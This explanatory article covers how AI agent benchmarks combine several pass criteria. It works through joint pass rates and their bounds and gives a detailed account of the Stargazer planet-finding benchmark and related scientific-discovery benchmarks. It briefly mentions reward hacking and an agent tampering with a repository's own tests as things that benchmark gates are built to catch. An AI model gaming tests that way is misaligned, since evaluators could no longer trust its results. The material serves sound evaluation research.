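# Requiring several pass criteria at once in AI agent evaluations

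## What does it mean to require several gates at once?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a code interpreter or a file system, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which consist of a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method. A single measurement often cannot show whether an agent has done a task. A software patch may fix the reported bug but break another feature, and a formula may fit a set of measurements but describe the wrong physical system. Some benchmarks therefore count a task as solved only when an attempt meets several criteria at once.

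Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. Each run of a task is an attempt, which Anthropic calls a "trial". Because a model's output varies between runs, evaluators usually collect several attempts per task. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, assesses some aspect of each attempt.

When the grader produces a number, such as the average distance between predicted and observed values, that number is a metric. A criterion with a threshold for the metric is a gate, which an attempt either passes or fails. The threshold represents a judgement about quality. *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek's teaching module on educational testing, uses testing theorist Michael Kane's distinction between the performance standard, which is the level of competence wanted, and the passing score, which is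 the point on the scale that represents it. For example, "explains the data as well as the noise allows" would be a performance standard, and "average error below twice the measurement noise" would be a passing score based on someone's choice of the factor of two.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) ran each agent eight times on each of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. An agent's pass rate on a task is the share of its runs that pass. The average of these rates over all the tasks estimates the chance that the agent passes a randomly chosen task on a single run.

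### Rules for combining criteria

The vocabulary for combining criteria comes from examinations of people. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) distinguishes three rules for medical students who sit several tests. Under a conjunctive rule, the student must pass every test. Under a disjunctive rule, one pass is enough, as when a student may retake an examination. A compensatory rule adds or averages the scores, so a strong result on one test can make up for a weak result on another. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman), a study of how pupils are selected for gifted programmes, uses the shorter names "and", "or" and "mean".

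Suppose an attempt scores 0.95 for fit and 0.35 for identification, and the threshold for each is 0.60. The attempt fails under the conjunctive rule and passes under the disjunctive one. It also passes under a compensatory rule with the same threshold, because the high fit score offsets the low identification score and brings the mean to 0.65.

When the criteria are yes-or-no verdicts with equal weights, all of these rules average the verdicts and differ only in the pass mark. With m criteria, a pass mark of 1 gives the conjunctive rule, and a pass mark of 1/m gives the disjunctive rule. A pass mark between these allows some failures, regardless of which criteria failed.

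Many recent benchmarks use a mixed form, in which some criteria are gates and the rest earn partial credit. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, has a compact version for its single-turn tasks:

score = G × (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

Here G is 1 if the attempt meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, an attempt that misses only the last criterion scores 5/6, or 0.83, if that criterion is optional and 0 if it is mandatory. The benchmark's code gets the same result by subtracting 1 from the weighted fraction for each failed mandatory criterion and replacing negative totals with zero. The weighted fraction never exceeds 1, so a single such failure brings the score to 0.

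*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks, adds a milder device than a gate, called a blocker. A failed gate sets the score to zero, while a failed blocker caps it below full credit, for example at 0.60. A patch whose weighted criteria add up to 0.85 would keep that score if it passed all the blockers and gates, drop to 0.60 if it failed a blocker with that cap, and drop to 0 if the agent had tampered with the repository's own tests and the task had a gate against it. Only 14 of the 100 tasks have gates.

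*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) calls the mixed form "gate-and-score". It is meant to prevent reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. One task requires a program to control a milling machine. The program must pass a check for collisions and gouging before it earns any credit for how closely the simulated part matches the reference shape.

Pass rules can also be nested. According to Onishi and colleagues (2018), who studied Japan's certification examination for family doctors, the clinical skills part of the United States medical licensing examination required candidates to pass three components separately. Within one component, however, examiners combined scores for physical examination and written notes in a compensatory way. Calling an evaluation "conjunctive" is therefore incomplete without specifying the level at which criteria must be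 passed separately.

### Ten attempts and two gates

Suppose an agent receives measurements from an unknown system and must submit a model of it, much as agents must infer planets from the motion of stars in the benchmark that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Stargazer*. A fit gate checks how closely the submitted model reproduces the data. An identification gate checks whether the agent has found the system that generated them. Ten invented attempts might turn out like this:

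| | Passes identification | Fails identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes fit | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Fails fit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The totals at the edges give the per-gate pass rates, 80% for fit and 50% for identification. The top left cell gives the joint pass rate, the share of attempts that pass both gates, as 40%. Four attempts reproduce the data with the wrong system. One attempt has the right system but estimates its parameters too inaccurately to reproduce the data.

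The number of attempts that pass both gates can vary while the per-gate rates stay the same. If x attempts pass both, then 8 − x pass only fit, 5 − x pass only identification, and x − 3 pass neither. None of these counts can be negative, so x must be 3, 4 or 5.

| Pass both | Only fit | Only identification | Neither | Joint pass rate | Pass at least one | Mean of the two gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
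| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 50% | 80% | 65% |

All three rows have the same per-gate rates and the same compensatory average of 65%, but their joint rates range from 30% to 50%. A reader who has only the published per-gate rates can calculate the average but not the joint rate, which requires the verdicts for each attempt.

### How far the joint rate can move

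The same reasoning works for any number of gates. Write p₁, p₂, …, pₘ for the pass rates at m gates and J for the joint rate. Then

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ J ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ)

The upper bound holds because an attempt that passes every gate also passes the hardest one. The lower bound comes from counting failures. A share 1 − p₁ of attempts fails the first gate, 1 − p₂ fails the second, and so on. The share that fails at least one gate cannot exceed the sum of these shares, and it equals the sum only when no attempt fails more than one gate. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the lower bound. The two bounds are known as the Fréchet inequalities, and no one can tighten them without more information about how the verdicts are related.

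The range widens quickly as gates accumulate. If every gate has a pass rate of 90%:

| Number of gates | Lowest possible joint rate | Joint rate if independent | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 66% | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 90% |

Gates are independent when passing some of them doesn't change the chance of passing the others. The joint rate is then the product of the per-gate rates, as in the table of ten attempts, where 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Anthropic applies the same multiplication to repeated runs, where an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on all of three runs about 42% of the time. Without the assumption of independence, the bounds allow the chance of succeeding on all three to be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

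Overlapping gates partly test the same strengths and weaknesses, so an attempt that passes one is more likely to pass the other, and the joint rate is higher than the product of their separate pass rates. In the extreme case, the gates are nested. If every attempt that passes identification also passes fit, the joint rate equals the identification rate, as in the bottom row of the three possibilities above, and the fit gate never changes a verdict. Five gates nested this way give the same verdicts as the strictest one alone, so the number of gates doesn't by itself show how strict a benchmark is.

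A change that helps an agent pass one gate can also make it less likely to pass another. For example, an agent that adds spurious components to its model to reduce the remaining error is more likely to pass the fit gate but less likely to pass the identification gate. The joint pass rate then falls below the product of the individual pass rates.

Multiplying published pass rates can give the wrong joint pass rate, even when the gates are independent on each task. For example, a benchmark might have two gates, each with a 90% pass rate on the easy half of the tasks and a 10% pass rate on the hard half. If the gates are independent on each task, the joint pass rate is 81% on the easy tasks and 1% on the hard ones, or 41% overall. But each gate's overall pass rate is 50%, and multiplying those rates gives 25%.

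The results of Vidgen and colleagues fit this pattern. Their leading agent, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of a task's criteria on average and met all of them on 24.0% of attempts. The tasks have about four criteria each, and an agent that met each of four criteria independently 39.5% of the time would meet all four on roughly 2% of attempts. Part of the gap between 2% and 24.0% comes from tasks with a single criterion, where the two measures are the same, and much of the rest probably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks.

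### Validity and discrimination

Designers make two claims for conjunctive rules. One is that a pass then means what it should. This is a claim about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. The other is that the rules improve discrimination, which is how reliably a score separates two models of different ability, given the number of tasks.

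Liu and colleagues make both claims in one paragraph, though each needs its own argument. They write that their conjunctive rule "prevents trivial solutions", meaning submissions that achieve a good fit without finding the right planets, and that it provides "finer discrimination between models" than either of two of its criteria alone.

The case for validity can rest largely on the task itself. If a contract review is useless without the termination clause, an attempt that omits the clause should not pass, however good the rest is. Vidgen and colleagues justify their rule this way, arguing that every criterion is a must-have and a task with one missing is incomplete. Onishi and colleagues list patient safety and proficiency in distinct competencies among the reasons for making doctors pass each part of an examination. A critic can dispute such an argument without comparing models, by showing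 that a criterion is not essential or that a threshold is badly placed.

How well a benchmark separates models depends on the models as well as the task. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats a benchmark as helpful to developers when its scores show which of two models is stronger. In its experiments, the spread of scores relative to the noise predicted whether decisions made on small models would hold for large ones, while a wide spread alone was not enough. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which a benchmark gives nearly every model the same score and so ranks them by noise.

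A test can have either validity or discrimination without the other. A joint test may define success correctly but be so strict that every current model fails it, in which case it doesn't discriminate among them at all. A test that ranked models by the length of their answers might discriminate very well without measuring the ability in question. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) conflates the two properties by defining a benchmark's validity by how much its items discriminate among frontier models.

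Neither the joint pass rate nor the single-metric rates are always better at distinguishing two agents. Two agents that both score 80% for fit and 50% for identification can have joint rates of 30% and 50%, so only the joint rate distinguishes them. But an agent with 80% for fit and 50% for identification can have the same 40% joint rate as an agent with 40% for fit and 90% for identification, even though they differ on both single metrics.

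Experience with examinations gives some reason for caution about combined verdicts. Möltner and colleagues analysed three tests that medical students in Heidelberg had to pass separately. Each test had a reliability above 0.75, yet the estimated agreement between the overall verdicts of two equivalent sets of tests was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, only seven of the 147 students had failed any test, and the agreement statistic tends to be low when almost everyone receives the same verdict. The same problem arises with a benchmark on which almost every attempt fails.

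Published agent results also show that the choice of rule can change which model ranks first. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) scored the same financial research tasks in two ways. Claude Opus 5 led on the weighted share of criteria met, with 87.59%, while GPT-5.6 Sol led on the share of tasks with every criterion met, with 71.54%. To establish which rule separates models more reliably, an evaluation would also have to compare the joint score with each single metric on the same attempts and estimate the noise in each. Such estimates are uncommon, as only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

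## How does a four-gate test of scientific model fitting work?

In Stargazer, an agent receives measurements of a star's changing velocity and must infer which planets orbit the star. Liu and colleagues, several of them at the University of Toronto, released the benchmark in April 2026. A task counts as solved only if a single submission passes four gates. Two test how well the proposed planets fit the measurements, and two test whether the agent identified the planets correctly.

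### The velocity signal

A planet and its star orbit their common centre of mass. The star's light shifts slightly towards blue as the star moves towards the observer, and towards red as it moves away. The size of the shift gives the star's velocity along the line of sight, which astronomers call its radial velocity. Jupiter shifts the Sun's velocity by about 12.4 m/s over its 12-year orbit, while the Earth shifts it by about 0.1 m/s over a year.

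If the planets barely disturb one another, their effects on the star simply add up:

v(t) = γ + Σ Kⱼ [cos(νⱼ(t) + ωⱼ) + eⱼ cos ωⱼ]

Here γ is the steady velocity of the whole system, and the sum runs over the planets. The amplitude Kⱼ grows with the planet's mass. The eccentricity eⱼ measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, and ωⱼ gives the orientation of the ellipse. The angle νⱼ(t) is the planet's position on its orbit at time t, which depends on its period, its starting position and the eccentricity. A circular orbit produces a sine wave, and eccentricity makes the wave lopsided.

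The agent has to work backwards from a few dozen noisy values of v(t) to the number of planets and the orbit of each.

### Building the tasks

A simulator generates 100 of the 120 tasks, each from one random seed. Each simulated star has one to four planets, with periods of 2 to 300 days and minimum masses of 0.01 to 1 times Jupiter's mass. Radial velocities reveal only a minimum mass because a heavy planet on a tilted orbit can produce the same signal as a lighter planet on an orbit seen edge-on. Around a star of the Sun's mass, such planets on circular orbits produce radial-velocity amplitudes of about 0.3 to 160 m/s. The measurement noise is about 0.5 to 5 m/s, so a small planet's signal can be well below the noise.

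For each task, the simulator has a 25% chance of inserting a pair of planets whose periods are close to a simple ratio, such as 2:1 or 3:2. It also has a 40% chance of adding noise that rises and falls with the star's rotation, which an agent can mistake for a planet. Each task has 30 to 100 observations spanning two to four times the shortest planetary period, so an outer planet may not complete an orbit in that time. Liu and colleagues discarded candidate tasks whose data could not identify the planets even in principle.

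Each simulated task has a difficulty score, which is the sum of points for six factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Planets | 1 for each planet, up to 4 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0 if above 5, 1 if above 2, 2 if above 1, otherwise 3 |
| Near-resonant pairs | 1 for one pair, 2 for two or more |
| Observing span divided by shortest period | 0 if at least 3, 1 if at least 2, otherwise 2 |
| Number of observations | 0 for 80 or more, 1 for 50 to 79, 2 for 30 to 49, 3 for fewer |
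| Noise from the star's rotation | 0 if absent, otherwise 1 to 3 depending on its size |

Totals above 10 count as 10. The 20 Easy tasks score 1 or 2, the 40 Medium tasks score 3 to 6, and the 40 Hard tasks score 7 to 10. An Easy task therefore has either one planet and at most one extra point, or two planets and no extra points. The designers first based the points on their judgement of what usually causes human analysts to fail. After pilot runs, they adjusted the points and tier boundaries so that pass rates fell steadily with difficulty.

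The other 20 tasks use archival observations of real stars.

### From data to submission

The agent receives the observation times, the velocities with their uncertainties, and the star's mass. It alternates between reasoning and calling a tool. One tool runs Python code, and the other submits a proposed planetary system. The prompt contains instructions for a six-step analysis and warnings about common mistakes.

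For most of the work, the agent follows a routine that astronomers also use. It first computes a periodogram, which shows how well a sine wave of each trial period fits the velocities. It fits a full orbit at the strongest peak, subtracts that planet's effect and searches the remainder for another signal. Once it has several candidates, it fits them all together, because each planet's signal distorts the first estimates of the others.

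The task's difficulty determines how many steps and tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) the agent can use, and whether it gets 3, 5 or 10 submissions. After each submission, the agent learns which of the four gates it passed, and it can revise its scientific model and try again. Only the best submission counts. An agent can therefore pass on its tenth submission after nine rounds of feedback, whereas an astronomer studying a new star has no comparable way to find out that the number of planets is wrong.

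### The two fit gates

The evaluator calculates the velocity curve from the submitted orbits and compares it with the observations, so an agent can't pass a fit gate by overstating how well its model fits.

The first fit gate uses the root-mean-square residual, a typical distance between observed velocities vᵢ and predicted velocities v̂ᵢ over n observations:

RMS = √[(1/n) Σ (vᵢ − v̂ᵢ)²] ≤ 1.5 × median measurement uncertainty

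A perfect model leaves only noise, which gives a ratio of about 1. The factor of 1.5 allows for imperfect parameters. Because independent errors add as squares, a model exactly at the limit leaves unexplained variation of √(1.5² − 1) = 1.12 times the noise, not 0.5 times. An undetected planet on a circular orbit would cause that much variation if its signal had an amplitude of about 1.6 times the noise.

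The second fit gate uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which weighs fit against complexity. For measurements with known uncertainties σᵢ, a standard form is

BIC = Σ [(vᵢ − v̂ᵢ)/σᵢ]² + k ln n

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Lower values are better, and each planet usually adds five parameters. The submission passes if its BIC is better than that of a flat line, meaning a star with constant velocity and no planets. This gate matters most when the signal is weak. The flat line itself may then be close enough to the data to pass the residual gate, and the BIC comparison rejects models that explain nothing beyond it. Since the comparison is always with zero planets, a model with one planet too many can still pass easily.

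### The two identification gates

The count gate requires the submitted number of planets to equal the true number. It is meant to catch both missing and invented planets.

The match gate checks the orbits. It first has to decide which submitted planet corresponds to which true planet, since an agent may list them in any order. The evaluator pairs them one to one according to a distance dᵢⱼ, which measures how far the orbital elements of true planet i are from those of submitted planet j. It doesn't pair planets whose distance exceeds 5. The match score is then

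S = (1/|M|) Σ exp(−dᵢⱼ) − 0.25 × |true number − submitted number|

where M is the set of pairs, |M| is their number, and the sum runs over them. A perfectly recovered planet has distance 0 and contributes 1. At a distance of 1 the contribution falls to 0.37, and at the cut-off of 5 it is below 0.01. The submission passes if S is at least 0.8. With the right number of planets, and all of them equally far from the truth, each may have a distance of at most −ln 0.8 = 0.22. Unpaired planets drop out of the average and don't count as zeros, which opens a loophole for partly correct answers.

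A submission can fail because of a single wrong orbital element. It must give the orbit's shape and period, as well as the planet's mean longitude, an angle that specifies where the planet is on its orbit at the time of the first observation. Suppose an agent correctly fits a planet with a period of 31.2 days but gives its position at the midpoint of a 107-day observing run. The planet has completed about 1.7 orbits by then, so the submitted angle is off by roughly 100 degrees. In written advice to some agents, Liu and colleagues identified this angle as the most common source of failure at the match gate.

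If the number of planets is off by one, the penalty limits S to at most 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, below the match gate's threshold of 0.8. Every submission that passes the match gate therefore also passes the count gate, so the count gate never changes the overall verdict. The published rates fit this, since no model on any tier passed the match gate more often than the count gate. The count verdict still helps the agent distinguish a wrong number of planets from inaccurate orbits.

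### The argument for requiring all four

Liu and colleagues write that requiring an agent to pass all four gates makes the benchmark "physically meaningful rather than a pure curve-fitting exercise". An agent could succeed by submitting any combination of waves that followed the data closely if only the fit gates applied, or by guessing a number between one and four if only the count gate applied.

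The residual gate adds a precision requirement to the match gate. Suppose a planet's signal has an amplitude of 29.3 m/s in data with noise of 1.05 m/s, and the agent gets everything right except the amplitude, which is off by 10%. Subtracting the agent's model leaves a wave with an amplitude of 2.9 m/s. Combined with the noise, this gives a residual of about 2.3 m/s, or 2.2 times the measurement uncertainty, and the attempt fails. For a planet whose signal barely exceeds the noise, the same percentage error would hardly affect the residual.

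The designers claim that the four-gate rule distinguishes models more finely than the match gate or the count gate alone. Any attempt that passes the match gate also passes the count gate, so the joint verdict differs from the match verdict only when an attempt's planets are accurate enough to match but the attempt fails a fit gate. Any advantage over the match gate in telling models apart must come from those attempts.

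### One success and one failure

The published record of a successful attempt comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a Medium task with random seed 96. The system has two planets, with periods of 31.2 and 117.6 days, and the 75 observations cover only 106.7 days. The task has a difficulty score of 3, with two points for the planets and one for the number of observations.

GPT-5.2 first computed a periodogram, whose highest peak was near 105 days. A sine wave with that period left a residual of 10.68 m/s, about ten times the measurement uncertainty. The agent then fitted one planet on an eccentric orbit. The estimated period rose to 300 days, the upper limit of the search range, and the residual was still 9.16 m/s. An estimate stuck at the edge of its range usually means something is wrong with the model. The agent did not submit this fit. It searched the remaining signal and found a strong peak at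 31.0 days. Fitting both planets together corrected the longer period to 116.6 days and reduced the residual to 1.13 m/s. The agent submitted this solution at step 11 and passed all four gates on the first try.

The same attempt shows that a poor model can easily pass the BIC gate when the signal is strong. The final model beat the flat line by 513 BIC points per observation. By the formula above, the flat line's squared error was therefore about 515 per observation, in units of the squared uncertainty, and the initial sine wave's was about 102. The sine wave had one planet too few and the wrong period, yet it would have beaten the flat line by more than 400 points per observation. The penalty for the ten parameters of two planets is 10 × ln 75, or 43 points for the whole dataset. Only the residual gate would have kept the sine wave from passing on fit.

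The failed attempt comes from GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on a Hard task with seed 196. The three planets have periods of 76, 112 and 167 days, each about one and a half times the one before. Their combined signals shift the peaks of the periodogram, and there are only 43 observations. The number of planets, the two near-resonant pairs and the number of observations bring the difficulty score to 7.

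The agent found a first planet with a period of about 116 days, then a second signal near 166 days. Fitting two planets together gave periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days and a residual of 1.08 m/s. With noise of 0.93 m/s, the limit on the residual was about 1.40 m/s. The agent's first two submissions contained input errors (a mean longitude set to zero and a wrong inclination) and had residuals of 7.71 and 9.39 m/s. The third described the fitted model correctly and passed both fit gates, but failed both identification gates.

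| | GPT-5.2, seed 96 | GPT-5-mini, seed 196 |
|---|---|---|
| True periods (days) | 31.2, 117.6 | 76, 112, 167 |
| Submitted periods (days) | 31.1, 116.6 | 111.7, 164.5 |
| Residual (m/s) | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| Residual divided by uncertainty | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| BIC gate | pass | pass |
| Match score | 0.932 | −0.008 |
| Planets submitted / true | 2 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Verdict | pass | fail |

GPT-5-mini made seven more submissions. It repeated the same two-planet solution several times, tried a one-planet model and made small parameter changes, but it never tried three planets. The attempt used all ten submissions and 40 steps. It also used about 730,000 tokens, compared with 68,000 for the successful attempt.

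The agent may have found two of the three real planets, since its submitted periods of 111.7 and 164.5 days are within 0.3% of the true 112 and 1.5% of the true 167. The fit may have distorted these planets' other orbital elements to absorb the effect of the missing one. Liu and colleagues instead describe both periods as aliases, false periods produced by the interplay of the signals with one another and with the timing of the observations. The match score is consistent with two real planets, because adding back the penalty of 0.25 leaves an average similarity of 0.24, well above what unrelated orbits would earn. The attempt deserves to fail on either reading because it misses the 76-day planet, but "fitted the data with the wrong planets" may be too harsh a description.

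### Moving the match threshold

Liu and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the 0.8 threshold by recalculating the pass rates at 0.72 and 0.88. Most submissions scored above 0.9 or below 0.5, and only 17% scored between 0.70 and 0.90. Every model's overall pass rate changed by less than 5 percentage points, and they conclude that the rankings are stable.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The changes are larger within the Medium tier, as the four highest-scoring models there show:

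| Medium pass rate | Threshold 0.72 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 40.9% | 35.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.9% | 33.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 38.0% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.0% | 30.0% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.2 gains 9 points from the looser threshold and loses almost nothing from the stricter one, which moves it from fourth place to a tie for first. On Hard tasks, GPT-5.2 leads at the standard threshold with 5.8%. At 0.88, only Kimi-K2.5 solves any Hard tasks, with a pass rate of 0.8%, though it has the lowest overall pass rate of the eight models. That 0.8% is one successful attempt out of 120, from three runs of 40 tasks.

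Changing the score threshold by 10% changes the required accuracy by more than 10%. Under the exponential formula, the permitted distance per planet is 0.33 at a threshold of 0.72, 0.22 at 0.80 and 0.13 at 0.88. At 0.72, passing the match gate also no longer guarantees that a submission has the right number of planets. A submission with one planet too many or too few can score up to 0.75, so it could pass the match gate, and the count gate would have to reject it.

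### Agents and conventional programs

Liu and colleagues ran eight language models three times on each task. The newest, including Gemini-3.1-Pro, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex, date from early 2026. In June 2026 the project's site still listed the same eight, so there are no published Stargazer scores for later models. A single model generation can make a large difference in this kind of work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 workflows contributed by researchers, Claude Opus 4.8 solves 10.5% and Claude Opus 5 solves 30.0%.

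Two programs without a language model served as baselines. One was a classical analysis pipeline. The other used nested sampling, a statistical method that explores the whole range of possible parameters and estimates how probable each model is.

| Pass rate | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical pipeline | 95.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% |
| Nested sampling | 95.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |
| Best language model on each tier | 80.0% | 35.0% | 5.8% |

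The classical pipeline solved 19 of the 20 Easy tasks, 14 of the 40 Medium tasks and 2 of the 40 Hard tasks. No agent did clearly better on any tier. Standard methods fail on Hard tasks almost as often as the agents do, so the low scores there can't be attributed to a weakness specific to language models.

On Easy tasks, part of the agents' deficit comes from the budget. The baselines always finish, while an agent can run out of steps or tokens before it submits anything. GPT-5.2 passed only 40.0% of its Easy attempts. Among attempts with at least one submission, it passed the BIC and count gates every time, the residual gate 93.1% of the time and the match gate 86.2% of the time. By the lower bound for joint pass rates, at least 79% of these attempts passed all four gates, so about half or more of all its Easy attempts must have ended without a submission. The joint pass rate therefore also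 depends on submitting an answer in time, which isn't one of the four gates.

When Liu and colleagues added instructions to the prompt on period searches, orbit fitting and when to submit, GPT-5.3-codex rose from 4.2% to 25.6% on Hard tasks and Gemini-3.1-Pro from 5.0% to 16.7%. At least some Hard tasks that both baselines fail can therefore be solved under the four gates. The designers attribute most of the improvement to efficiency, because the instructions helped agents submit before the budget ran out.

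### Real stars

In three runs, none of the eight models passed any of the 20 tasks based on real observations. The task files omit the names of the stars and instruments to prevent the models from recalling published results. The correct answers come from the astronomical literature, and Liu and colleagues checked them by refitting each system with RadVel, a standard program for radial velocities.

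The list includes systems that should be easy, such as 51 Pegasi. Its planet, discovered in 1995, shifts the star's velocity by 56 m/s, and the task supplies 639 observations. But real data bring difficulties that the simulator mostly leaves out. The 51 Pegasi observations come from six instruments, each with its own zero point, and the agent has to estimate these zero points along with the orbit.

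Several submissions came close to passing. For HD 69830, a star with three small planets, GPT-5.2, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro each recovered all three periods but overestimated the amplitudes. GPT-5.2 gave 8.30, 7.23 and 2.87 m/s, compared with published values of 3.51, 2.66 and 2.20 m/s. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave nearly the same wrong values. When different models make the same error, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the data or the usual fitting procedure, than separate reasoning mistakes.

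The designers kept one system, GJ 876, because the usual method of adding up each planet's effect on the star fails there. Its four planets pull on one another so strongly that an accurate model has to simulate their mutual attraction. Several agents noticed a persistent residual signal at about 30 days, and some speculated about interactions between planets, but none of them abandoned the additive equation.

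Some of the benchmark's reference answers are questionable. Two tasks use the same 190 observations of HD 10180, but the reference answer is five planets for one and seven for the other, so an agent that answers consistently must fail at least one of them. For HD 215152 the reference answer is two planets, although the title of the 2018 discovery paper cited by the benchmark gives four. Astronomers also dispute some of the planets of GJ 581. These cases can't explain failure on all 20 tasks, but they make false fails likely on a few. Neither baseline has a published score on the real tasks, so it is unknown whether a conventional program given the same data would pass any of them.

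## Can an answer fit the data and still be wrong about the system?

Like Stargazer, several other benchmarks published in 2026 test fit and identification separately, and their results give some idea of how often an agent achieves one without the other.

### Why fit and identification come apart

Suppose someone takes a measurement at the same time every day. A wave that repeats every 10 days completes 0.1 cycles between readings, and a wave that repeats every 21.8 hours completes 1.1 cycles. Whole cycles don't change the reading, so both waves can fit the same data. If one is the real signal, the other's period is called an alias. Liu and colleagues attribute one failed Stargazer attempt to aliases.

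A flexible model can fit data from almost any system. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points taken at different times. Formulas written by language models can also fit the data and be wrong about the system. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a nuclear physics task on which one language model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist.

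*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) shows how badly such a formula can fail outside the data. In its benchmark, an agent buys experiments on an invented system, writes a program that describes the system, and is scored on predictions for experiments it never saw. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had to model two competing populations. Between its first program and its last, error on the purchased data fell by 76%, but error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The limit for passing was 0.1. At the lowest feed rate, the last program gave one population, b, a growth rate of −0.427b + 0.441b². This is negative for small populations and positive above b = 0.97, where the population grows without bound. The agent's experiments at that feed rate never reached 0.97, so the error did not show in the fit.

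Two laws can also agree over the range that someone has measured. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, known as the substrate, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. The textbook reaction rates are:

competing: v = VS / [K(1 + I/Kᵢ) + S]

attaching elsewhere: v = VS / [(1 + I/Kᵢ)(K + S)]

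S and I are the concentrations of substrate and drug, V is the maximum rate, and K and Kᵢ are constants describing how readily the substrate and drug bind. If V = 100, K = 10 and I = Kᵢ, the two laws give rates of 0.498 and 0.495 at S = 0.1, and 98.0 and 49.5 at S = 1,000. With measurements accurate to 2%, one reading at the high concentration is enough to tell the laws apart. At the low concentration, separating them by three standard errors would take about 150 readings, and that many would be enough only if the constants were already known.

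Collecting more data of the same kind cannot settle some questions, such as the true masses of most Stargazer planets. A system is identifiable if the available data can in principle distinguish it from the alternatives. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes an "identifiability bottleneck", in which several hypotheses fit limited data equally well, so fit alone cannot show which is true. The paper's remedy is to run experiments for which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, such as the one with a high substrate concentration.

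### Familiar laws and altered twins

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) directly compares predicting data with identifying the law behind them. Its benchmark, Synthetic Universes, pairs familiar physical laws with altered twins. In one pair, gravity weakens with the square of distance in the familiar version and with distance to the power 2.3 in the twin. The agent, a version of Claude Code with Python tools, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and reports an equation.

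To pass the predictive test, the equation must keep its normalised error within 0.10 on both a continuation of the observed trajectory and a new trajectory with different starting conditions. A separate mechanism test compares the equation's form with the true law over a fixed range, treating algebraically equivalent forms as the same. In the gravity pair, this includes checking the exponent. The predictive test acts as a fit gate and the mechanism test as an identification gate, although Chauhan reports their results separately instead of combining them into one verdict.

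Twenty trials produced an equation that the grading program could read:

| | Recovers the mechanism | Misses the mechanism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes prediction | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Fails prediction | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Agents passed the prediction test in 50% of trials, the mechanism test in 35%, and both in 20%, close to the 17.5% expected if the two results were independent. They found the mechanism in four of the ten trials where they predicted well and in three of the ten where they predicted badly. Two of the four joint passes came from familiar laws, so agents passed both tests in only two of the 18 readable trials with altered laws.

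The four families of altered laws that Chauhan considers sound gave very different results:

| Altered law | Passes prediction | Recovers the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Spring (exponent 1.3 instead of 1) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity (exponent 2.3 instead of 2) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag (exponent 1.6 instead of 1) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Pendulum (extra dependence on angle) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Drag slows every object towards rest, so trajectories from different drag laws tend to converge. In one trial, the agent's own analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but the agent chose the familiar linear law because it was simpler. The linear law still passed the predictive test, with errors of 0.023 and 0.084.

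The pendulum shows how two nonlinear effects can nearly cancel. The true restoring force is proportional to sin θ × (1 + 0.4|θ|). As the angle grows, the sine weakens the force relative to a linear law, while the added factor strengthens it. Between 0.5 and 1.2 radians (29 to 69 degrees), the ratio of force to angle therefore stays between 1.15 and 1.18 times its value at very small angles. One agent submitted a purely linear law and had errors below 0.01 on both trajectories. That law failed the mechanism test, which covered a wider range of angles.

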